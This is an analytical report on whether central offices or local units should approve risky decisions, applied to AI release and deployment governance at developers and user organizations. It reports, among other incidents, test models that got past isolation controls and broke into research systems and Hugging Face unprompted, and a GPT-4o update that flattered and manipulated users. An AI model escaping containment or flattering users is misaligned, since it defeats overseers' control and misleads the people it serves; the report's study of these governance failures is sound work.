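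The extra visits improved compliance only slightly. According to Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, inspectors found many more plants at one or two times the legal limit, but no more at five or ten times. The regulator was already visiting the worst polluters. Those were the only plants it usually punished, so an ordinary plant had little reason to fear another inspection.

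Because the experiment changed both the number of inspections and the way plants were chosen, the researchers used a model to separate the two effects. They estimated that inspections targeted by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The threefold advantage comes from a simulation, since nobody tested adding the same number of targeted visits. The regulator also had poor information, because it had to judge a plant's pollution for a whole year from a couple of spot checks of about half an hour each.

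This bears on the random audits that the insurance group's risk office might carry out. Suppose the office suspects four of the twenty units, and each suspect has a 50 percent chance of hiding a risky tool, compared with 5 percent for each of the others. Six random audits would cover an average of 0.84 units that are hiding one, while auditing the four suspects and two others would cover 2.1. The office should still choose one or two units at random, because otherwise it would never learn whether it suspects the right ones.

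Discretion worked much less well in a study of hiring. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call center work. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it. Turnover was a major concern for the companies because half of their workers left within 99 days, after weeks of paid training. Once a location began using the test, its new workers stayed about 25 percent longer.

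Managers who overruled the hiring test more often made worse hires, which suggests that they weren't overruling it because they had noticed something it missed. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location who faced similar applicants, and found that when a manager's rate of overruling was one standard deviation higher, the people she hired stayed 6 to 7 percent less time. The test lengthened job tenure by about 26 percent at a location with an average rate of overruling, but by only about 9 percent at one with a rate one standard deviation higher.

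Some applicants whom managers passed over were hired a month or more later, which allowed a more direct comparison. The yellow and green applicants among them stayed 12 to 14 percent longer than the red applicants whom managers had chosen over them. Output records, which covered about a quarter of the hires, showed no sign that managers were giving up longer tenure to get faster workers.

The study did not assign discretion at random. Its data also left out job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes declined offers a less likely explanation. They also caution that a manager's judgment may be more useful in skilled jobs, or where she works with the people she hires. The managers in this study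 generally did not work with their hires, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

Discretion may have done better in Gujarat partly because inspectors took a pollution reading on each visit, which let the regulator find out whether its suspicions were right. A claims manager who insists that a failed test does not apply to her unit may also be right. Where errors would do little harm, the risk office could let her go ahead, record each exception, and check later whether the tools she exempted caused more incidents than tools that had passed.

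### When one unit's weakness exposes the rest

Central authority looks better in computer security. Liu, Huang and Lucas (2020), in *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches*, studied 504 American universities over four years and found fewer breaches at those that made information technology (IT) decisions centrally. The difference was greater at universities with more varied systems, at public universities, and at those that did a lot of research.

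Variety is usually an argument for local control, but Hayek and Alonso and colleagues had in mind cases where the right decision differs from unit to unit. In security, a chemistry department and a history department with different software still have much the same goal of keeping intruders out. The differences in their software make this goal harder to achieve, because someone has to understand the weaknesses of every system.

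*How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020), from Maryland Smith, the business school where two of the researchers work, gives their explanation. A single department can rarely afford a security specialist, but a central office can hire one and share the cost among departments. It can also warn every department when one finds a weakness. An attacker who gets into a poorly protected department may also reach other departments' data.

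These are correlations, and universities chose how to organize themselves. Those that centralized may also have had more money, more cautious leaders or data less attractive to attackers. *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2017), an earlier version of the work, corrected for the fact that universities choose whether to outsource their security. The choice to centralize raises the same problem. Decentralized universities may also overlook some of their breaches, in which case the true advantage of centralization would be larger than measured.

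*Data Breach Risk of IT Heterogeneity and IT Centrality in Multi-Branch Corporations* (Mohsin, Farokhnia Hamedani and Iyer, 2025) found a similar pattern in 456 American corporations. Those that concentrated their IT staff had fewer breaches, and those with more varied applications had more. Both relationships were stronger in companies with more IT equipment. The study adds useful evidence from outside universities, but it measures where IT staff work, which is not always where decisions are made. A company could put all its security experts at headquarters and still let each branch make its own security decisions.

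The finding on variety does not necessarily contradict the case for having units use several different AI models, because both studies measured whether breaches occurred and provided little information about how far each one spread. In the earlier example with twenty units, using several models made the largest failures rarer but failures in general more common, so counting only incidents would make the change look harmful.

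Banks provide some evidence about very large losses. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 American bank holding companies, which together held 78 percent of the banking system's assets in 2007. They built a yearly index of how much weight each bank gave to risk management, using six facts from public filings:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
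- whether that officer was a senior executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than average

The study's main measure of danger was "tail risk," the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days, which averaged 4.7 percent. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the following year was between 5 and 13 percent lower, a reduction of roughly 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points. Banks with a high index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

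A cautious bank may take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well, even if the officer did not cause the caution. Some evidence for this is that banks that lost heavily in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. The 13 percent figure comes from comparing each bank with itself in different years, so a permanent difference in culture can't explain it, but a bank could have become more cautious and promoted its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes are unlikely to explain the whole result, but they acknowledge that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

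It is also unclear what the risk officers did. Banks with a higher index at first seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but the link largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for the biggest banks' very large holdings.

The index measures standing within the bank, which is closer to real authority than a job title is. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, so having one no longer distinguished strong risk functions from weak ones. This evidence gives little reason to expect much from appointing a chief AI officer with a junior rank and no staff.

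### What separates the cases

The settings differ in who bore the harm, how soon errors showed, and whether anyone could check the outcome afterward.

| Study | Who bore the harm | When errors showed | Checking afterward | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandiera and colleagues (Punjab) | Taxpayers, in small amounts | At once, in the price | Easy | Local officers, where monitors were slow |
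| Duflo and colleagues (inspections) | People who breathe the air | Only during inspections | Poor | The regulator's own choice of targets, over random visits |
| Hoffman and colleagues (hiring) | The company and rejected applicants | Within months | Good for people hired, almost impossible for those rejected | Following the test |
| Liu and colleagues (universities) | The university and people whose data leaked | When someone noticed the breach | Partial | Central decisions |
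| Ellul and Yerramilli (banks) | Shareholders and, in a crisis, the public | Sometimes only after years | Mostly after the losses | A stronger central risk function |

Local authority did best where each mistake was small and an auditor could find it by comparing prices, while central authority did best where a mistake in one part of the organization could harm the rest and might stay hidden until it was large. This roughly matches what the theory of spillovers would predict.

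In the Gujarat inspections, the discretion that did better belonged to the regulator, which was the central body relative to the plants. The result is therefore not an exception to the pattern that local discretion does worse when outsiders bear the harm and checking is poor. When the plants chose their own auditors, the auditors covered for them. Together, the two Gujarat experiments support giving a central body control of the checking and the freedom to decide where to inspect.

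Five studies are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. The experiments in Punjab and on Gujarat's inspections both supported giving discretion to the people who knew more about the particular case, while the evidence for central control of security and banking risk is entirely correlational. Central control may work better for those risks, but careful organizations may also be more likely to centralize, which would make central control look better than it is.

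Experiments are unlikely to show whether central or local control better prevents disasters. If central control halved an organization's yearly chance of a serious breach from 2 percent to 1 percent, a one-year trial would need about 2,300 organizations in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Punjab's 600 officers were enough to detect a change in the price of pens because they bought supplies frequently.

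### Which conditions hold for AI

AI deployments vary on all three conditions, sometimes within one company. The leave chatbot in human resources is much like purchasing in Punjab. A wrong answer mostly affects the company's own staff, somebody usually notices when a holiday is missing from the calendar, and the department can compare saved answers with the written policy. If the risk office takes two months to approve such a tool, the Punjab result is a good reason to let the department approve it and check a sample of answers later.

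An agent that can search shared files is more like the university networks. One department's careless settings could expose everybody's data, and most departments lack the skills to test for that weakness. The variety of AI tools in use then strengthens the case for central expertise, as long as the central office has it. The same six-person office could be good at monitoring access to shared files but bad at monitoring chatbots that answer questions about leave.

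As in the hiring study, a company that uses a recruitment tool can see how long its new employees stay but not how the applicants it rejected would have performed. The tool's records do not fill this gap. The company could learn something about the mistakes it would otherwise miss by occasionally interviewing a few applicants whom the tool ranked low.

AI should make checking easier in one respect, because a company can set up the system to store every input and output. But someone still has to read the claims to tell which of the motor claims tool's decisions were right. Punjab's auditors had an easier job because they could compare the price paid for a pen with its market price.

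Speed is a bigger difference. Each office in Punjab recorded about 37 purchases of the 25 common items over two years. A claims tool could make that many decisions in a minute, so it might repeat the same mistake thousands of times before a year-end audit. Auditing afterward can replace prior approval only if it happens soon enough and the company can still reverse most of the damage. As a further safeguard, the company could give a unit full authority up to a fixed limit, like the officers' $1,000 in cash.

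AI systems also change faster than anything in these studies. A purchasing officer's skill at buying paper keeps its value from year to year. But when a vendor replaces the model behind a claims tool, a unit's experience with the tool may lose much of its value, and the central office's test results lose value too. Which of the two recovers faster probably depends on whether the change shows up in general tests or only in the unit's daily work.

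An organization with many AI proposals could run its own small experiment. Suppose the insurance group receives 200 low-risk proposals a year. It could send a random half to the risk office, let the units decide the rest, and record every deployment in the same way. The people checking the results shouldn't know who approved each tool. After a year, the group would have a fair estimate of the delay central review causes and of any large difference in common errors. It would learn almost nothing about rare disasters, so it should exclude any tool that could cause one.

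## How AI developers decide on releases

That experiment would leave out rare disasters, the main concern of the companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. All three centralize this decision. If a model helped somebody build a biological weapon, almost none of the harm would fall on the product team that wanted to launch it.

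Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on December 2. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), but seems not to have published a replacement by early December.

### Astra at OpenAI's gate

OpenAI begins its review by testing new frontier models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. If an ability reaches the level OpenAI calls High, the company must have safeguards in place before release. If it reaches Critical, the company must also have safeguards in place during development.

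In early August 2026, tests of an unreleased model called Astra showed large gains in programming and hacking. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

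OpenAI has previously treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that it had, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties. Before it was sure whether Astra had reached the Critical level, the company paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. After more tests, it decided that Astra did reach that level, the first of its models to do so, according to *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1.

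Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's safety leaders reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee accepts or rejects it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI mentioned none of these bodies in its August 7 announcement, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the advisers and executives agreed.

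By November, OpenAI had publicly released a model called GPT-6.2 Astra. The review seems to have affected the timing of the release and the safeguards used, but not whether OpenAI released the model.

After a launch, OpenAI looks for incidents through automated monitoring, staff reports and user complaints. It also records why it judged a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that judgment. This is useful because a later reviewer can check whether any of those conditions has occurred without repeating the whole assessment.

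### The same questions at three companies

Anthropic's review centers on a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each release. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, decide whether the report is adequate and what the company may do next. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed publicly.

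Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It sets "alert thresholds" below the levels it considers critical, which should prompt a closer look before a model becomes dangerous. If a model reaches a critical level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
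| What starts a review | The regular Risk Report, or a much more capable model | A new frontier model, a major internal agent, or a significant change in how people can use a model | A first external release, or a later version with material new capabilities |
| Who advises | Internal experts and staff, usually some outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal and external experts "as needed" |
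| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designee | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Role of the board | Learns of the decision afterward, but must approve some reports | Oversees decisions and can reverse them | Not specified |
| After launch | The next Risk Report covers departures from earlier plans | Monitoring and an incident response plan | Monitoring can lead to a revised safety case |

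The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named several internal councils that might approve a response when a model reached an alert threshold. The current version names none. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and notes how much depends on the company's own judgment. Google may well have a careful process, but outsiders cannot ask the person who made a decision to explain it if they don't know who that person is.

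Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gives the final decision on releases to the executives responsible for its AI governance program or their delegates. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) also leaves that decision to senior managers.

AI developers also make some use of local knowledge. Anthropic sends its board the staff's criticisms along with the Risk Report, which should make bad news harder to soften. The company must share the complete report with at least 200 employees. Until July, it had to share the report with all staff who held regular clearance. It decided that some of the material was too sensitive for that, so fewer people can now notice an error in those passages.

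### Use inside the company

Internal use does not pass the same gate as a public release at any of the three companies.

For risks of misuse, such as cyberattacks, Google DeepMind requires approval only for external releases, because it considers background checks and access limits enough to address the risk from its own staff. For models that could speed up AI research or escape human control, it also requires approval for "high-risk" internal uses.

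Anthropic's policy relies more on explaining internal use of models than on approving it in advance. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has publicly analyzed. In its next Risk Report, it must also consider whether its interim decisions to use such models internally still look reasonable. In practice, Anthropic also reviews models before using them internally, as it did for 24 hours with Claude Mythos Preview. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on this process.

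OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers major agents that only its own staff use. Its legal framework is narrower and applies only "in some cases" to internal use, for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Outside tests can also come late. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, one company said it had completed all outside tests for scheming, situational awareness and hacking before broad internal use, while another said its outside tests finished only afterward.

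An incident at OpenAI in 2026 showed that AI models can cause a security breach before anyone proposes releasing them. During internal cybersecurity tests, models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on the model involved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

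That explanation points to a weakness in any system that matches safeguards to measured capability. The company must guess how capable a model is before it can safely run the tests that measure its capability. If the guess is too low, the safeguards during testing will be too weak, and the tests themselves will be a dangerous deployment.

OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts, on models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20 percent to computing costs. OpenAI also paused some training for about two weeks and put its largest run on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of this kind.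 By November, OpenAI was describing separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Safety checks are moving earlier in the process, though mostly because of problems that occurred without them.

### The GPT-4o update

The frameworks focus on catastrophic abilities, so their thresholds can miss other kinds of bad releases. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI published its account a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

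OpenAI's update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who received it in a trial against the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the test and trial results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

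OpenAI trusted the user trial's results more than it should have. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably reward agreeable answers. The trial measured much the same thing, whether people liked what they saw, so it shared the training's flaw, and only the testers were in a position to notice anything else.

A hypothetical example shows how much a vague warning can matter. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault in its behavior. The standard tests pass 95 percent of sound updates but also 80 percent of faulty ones, because they were not designed to find this kind of fault. Testers say that something feels off with 60 percent of faulty updates and 10 percent of sound ones, regardless of the test results. An update that passes the tests has about a 9 percent chance of being faulty. If the testers are also uneasy about it, the chance is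 36 percent. With a risk that high, a week's delay to find out what bothers them would be a small drawback for a change in a chatbot's personality.

OpenAI noticed the problem within days. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, April 27, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It also announced several changes to its review:

- Problems with behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even if the test scores were good.
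- Spot checks and hands-on testing would carry more weight.
- Some users could volunteer to try updates early.
- The company would test for sycophancy before release.
- It would announce even small updates and their known limitations.

The first two changes address what went wrong in the decision by giving testers' judgment a formal role in it. But they leave the final choice with the people who misjudged the evidence in April, and a new sycophancy test will not catch a different fault that nobody has identified yet. How well the changes work depends largely on whether a tester can delay a launch because of unease she can't explain.

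### The Grok prompt changes

At xAI, central decision-makers had no chance to assess a change to Grok, the company's chatbot on the social network X, before it took effect. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. The change directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, and Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

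xAI said on X the next day that the change was unauthorized and violated its policies, and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review of prompt changes. Something similar had happened in February, when users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking anyone.

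After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on them, add checks to prevent employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

These remedies fit the failure well, and the second should be easy to implement. Software can refuse to install a change until another person has approved it, so the company would not need to rely on employees to remember the rule. Publishing the prompts also helps, because users had found both problems quickly and could now check the instructions themselves.

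Preventing unauthorized changes does not improve the judgment of the people who approve changes. In July 2025, an update to code that fed into Grok reactivated old instructions, and the chatbot posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler for about 16 hours. xAI apologized and removed the old code, but did not describe the update as unauthorized.

The large frameworks are poorly suited to prompt changes. An employee can change a prompt in minutes, and the change reaches every user at once. Yet it adds nothing to the model's capabilities, which Google DeepMind considers when deciding whether a later version needs a new assessment. A developer therefore needs a quick, simple review for small changes as well as a slow one for new models. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the GPT-4o update, which it had treated as fairly minor.

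### When the people who decide want the launch

Unlike the central offices in earlier examples, a developer's chief executive has a stake in particular tools. She answers for revenue, faces competitors who may launch first, and may own a good deal of the company. If she also decides whether a model is safe enough, the central decision-maker is biased too.

Centralization removes spillovers between units but does nothing about harm to the public. Like the recruitment unit with its agent, a developer that bears only part of the harm from a launch can profit even when the launch does more harm than good. An executive who weighs only the company's interests would approve such a launch even with perfect information.

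Competition makes this worse. A company that expects a rival to release a similar model anyway can argue that its own release adds little harm. Each rival can make the same argument, and then all of them release. All three frameworks allow this reasoning to some extent. Google DeepMind may treat weak safeguards on other companies' public models as a reason to judge that its own model adds little risk. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, although it has said it would do so publicly and only if this didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk.

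Anthropic has changed its position the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the company's earlier policies committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. In February 2026 the company replaced that promise with narrower ones. It will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

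Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. The argument is serious and may be correct, but a company that had found its old promise too hard to keep would be expected to say the same, and outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is true. Anthropic has at least added a check where the temptation to go ahead is greatest. When a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, appoints some of the company's directors.

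AI releases can fall very close to commercial deadlines. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists November 9, 2026, as the release date of Claude Fable 5.2 and November 10 as the first day of the company's presentations to investors for a public share offering. Nothing on the page suggests that the offering influenced the release, but executives deciding on a launch that week would have known that a late delay might worry investors.

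However, OpenAI held back work on Astra, and Anthropic initially kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, both at some commercial cost. In both cases the danger was hacking, which can also hurt the developer, as the break-in to OpenAI's own research systems showed. The GPT-4o update mainly put users at risk, and OpenAI released it despite a warning. Three cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with executives restraining themselves more readily when the company would share the harm.

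### Checks on the executives

OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by the chief executive, but to do so in time it must hear about the decision and the doubts about it. In the Bing test, one director reportedly learned of an important event informally. Anthropic's board normally receives the Risk Report only after the executives have approved it. By then the board can still correct a policy, but it may be too late to stop a particular launch.

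Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions and reviews major contracts. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. It also doesn't give the officer a fixed term or protection from dismissal, which would make disagreement easier. In October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. In Ellul and Yerramilli's study, banks with stronger risk functions had fewer extreme losses, and a founder's standing may strengthen the role. But a founder also has more to gain from the company's success than an ordinary employee, and a second approval adds less when both reviewers have the same incentives.

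Anthropic's employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy to any of several recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, they can take it to a board member. The board receives a quarterly update that covers even unfounded reports, so a manager who dismissed a complaint could not hide it entirely from the directors. The company also promises not to retaliate and not to use employment agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. These protections would help an employee who had seen a rule broken more than they would have helped GPT-4o's uneasy testers, since OpenAI had apparently broken no rule.

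METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, accepts no payment for its assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. This avoids the conflict of interest in Gujarat, where factories paid their own pollution auditors, but developers can still restrict what the public learns. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, but they also approved which private information METR could disclose.

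For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed each company as a whole, and it plans to repeat the exercise at intervals. This has a large advantage over a review before launch, because a developer can't avoid scrutiny by keeping a model internal. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work as embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, and provides for discussions with employees. Those discussions may be the most valuable part, because employees can tell an assessor about problems that no test was designed to find.

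Anthropic requires a full outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that could largely automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. This approval rule is close to the reform that worked in Gujarat, where a third party chose the auditors. The review's weakness is its timing, because reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, and executives have normally decided by then. Anthropic says it is working toward finishing the outside review before the board's review.

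All these checks work better when the company has promised something definite. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework commits OpenAI to little because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. An auditor can easily establish whether an evaluation was late. Anthropic itself reported a three-day delay of this kind in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It is much harder to audit whether the remaining risk was "acceptable".

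### Duties under California and EU law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of this voluntary system into law. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Such a developer must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning roughly an incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and follow it
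- explain in the framework how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
- publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger
- send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use
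- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and not retaliate against staff responsible for managing such risks who speak up

The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with the minimum revenue, that is 0.2 percent of annual sales, so the penalty alone will seldom outweigh the value of an early launch. Publicity and the protection for employees probably matter more.

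SB 53 lets each developer write the framework it must follow, so a sensible lawyer will advise against promising too much. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their SB 53 frameworks separate from their more ambitious voluntary ones. When OpenAI (2026) published its SB 53 framework in May 2026, it still called its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A developer that breaks a promise found only in its voluntary policy would therefore not necessarily violate the requirement to follow its SB 53 framework.

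The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must divide responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and independently checking the largest risks, and give each of these roles enough resources. They must also report on a model to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time they release it, and protect staff who raise concerns. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

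OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign, though the EU's AI Act still applies to it. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is enough to affect when a company releases a model. Neither the Act nor California's SB 53 requires developers to get a regulator's approval before a release, so executives still make that decision.

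### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, developers and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration calls AI in general "super intelligence." On December 3, the White House set deadlines for some of the commitments, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

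As of December 5, the first deadline was more than three weeks away, so it was too early to judge whether the companies would comply. Several already have safety teams. The auditors may be the larger change, especially at companies that have had less outside scrutiny than OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's embedded assessors might meet the requirement, depending on what the government accepts as an audit.

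Oddly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Until then, an auditor may have little to check except whether a company followed its own procedures. The GPT-4o update might well have passed such an audit, since OpenAI had run its usual tests, consulted its testers and made a decision. An auditor could have caught the mistake only by asking why the company gave the testers' doubts so little weight.

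## How organizations that use AI divide approval between units and the center

A company that develops frontier models makes only a few major releases a year, so its chief executive can consider each one. Organizations that use AI have far more decisions to make, and most are much smaller. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). No central office could study that many closely, so large organizations often sort uses by risk and let units decide the less risky ones.

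### From registration to review

Suppose the insurance group adopts risk tiers. A new use then goes through five steps:

1. The unit enters it in a central register, stating what the tool does, what data it reads, what it can change and who is responsible for it.
2. The unit answers a few questions that place the use in a tier. Can the tool deny somebody something, move money, or open another unit's files?
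3. If every answer is no, the unit decides for itself. If any answer is yes, it sends the request to the risk office.
4. The risk office approves the use, refuses it, or sets conditions, such as a payment limit.
5. The unit monitors the tool, reports errors, and classifies the use again if the tool or its purpose changes.

The risk office would not review the leave chatbot as long as the chatbot can't open personnel files. The office would review the payments agent, and might approve it to pay bills under $500.

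The main advantage is that this saves time. If a full review takes one person four weeks, reviewing 200 proposals a year would take 800 weeks of work, and the six people in the risk office have about 270 in total. If units send up just 20 proposals, the reviews take 80 weeks, which leaves the office about 190 for monitoring, audits and advice.

High-risk uses can get a thorough review. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes how one bank approves a model that decides which customers get a higher credit limit. The team that built the model writes a "model card" covering the quality of its data, how its scores become decisions, and whether it disadvantages any group. The team gives special attention to customers near the cutoff, where a small change in the data could reverse the decision. Before the model goes live, an independent model-risk unit reviews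 the card with help from credit and regulatory experts, and internal auditors verify that everyone followed the steps.

### Who classifies a use

All of this depends on the second step, where the unit classifying a use usually wants to deploy it. Federal agencies provide the best evidence of the results, because they must publish their classifications.

US federal agencies follow a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) in effect creates two tiers. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, health or safety. An agency must test a high-impact use before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. Someone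 in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. An official then signs to accept the risk, and OMB wants that official to be at "the lowest appropriate level," preferably someone who answers for the results of the work. Each agency's chief AI officer runs the process and tracks the uses but does not normally make the decision, so the arrangement is federated, with much of the final say in the units.

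OMB limits self-classification by listing 15 categories of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, benefit decisions and hiring. An official who thinks a listed use is an exception must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time.

This is a good design because the center knows where to look. Suppose 20 of the insurance group's 200 proposals belong in the high tier, and the units wrongly put six of them in the low tier. If the risk office checks 30 of the 186 low-tier proposals at random, it will find about one of the six. But if 40 of the low-tier proposals fall in listed categories, and five of the six misclassified proposals are among them, the office can find those five by reading 40 written explanations.

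The design works only if exceptions require good explanations. Agencies judged 110 uses in the 2025 inventory to be exceptions to the presumption, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that this is hard to determine and that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all. However, her question would put many more uses in the high tier, including some where the AI has little effect on the decision.

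There is little sign that agencies relabeled uses wholesale. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had considered risky under the previous administration's rules, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and in more than half of the cases the agency again cited the "principal basis" test. Eight other uses gained the label.

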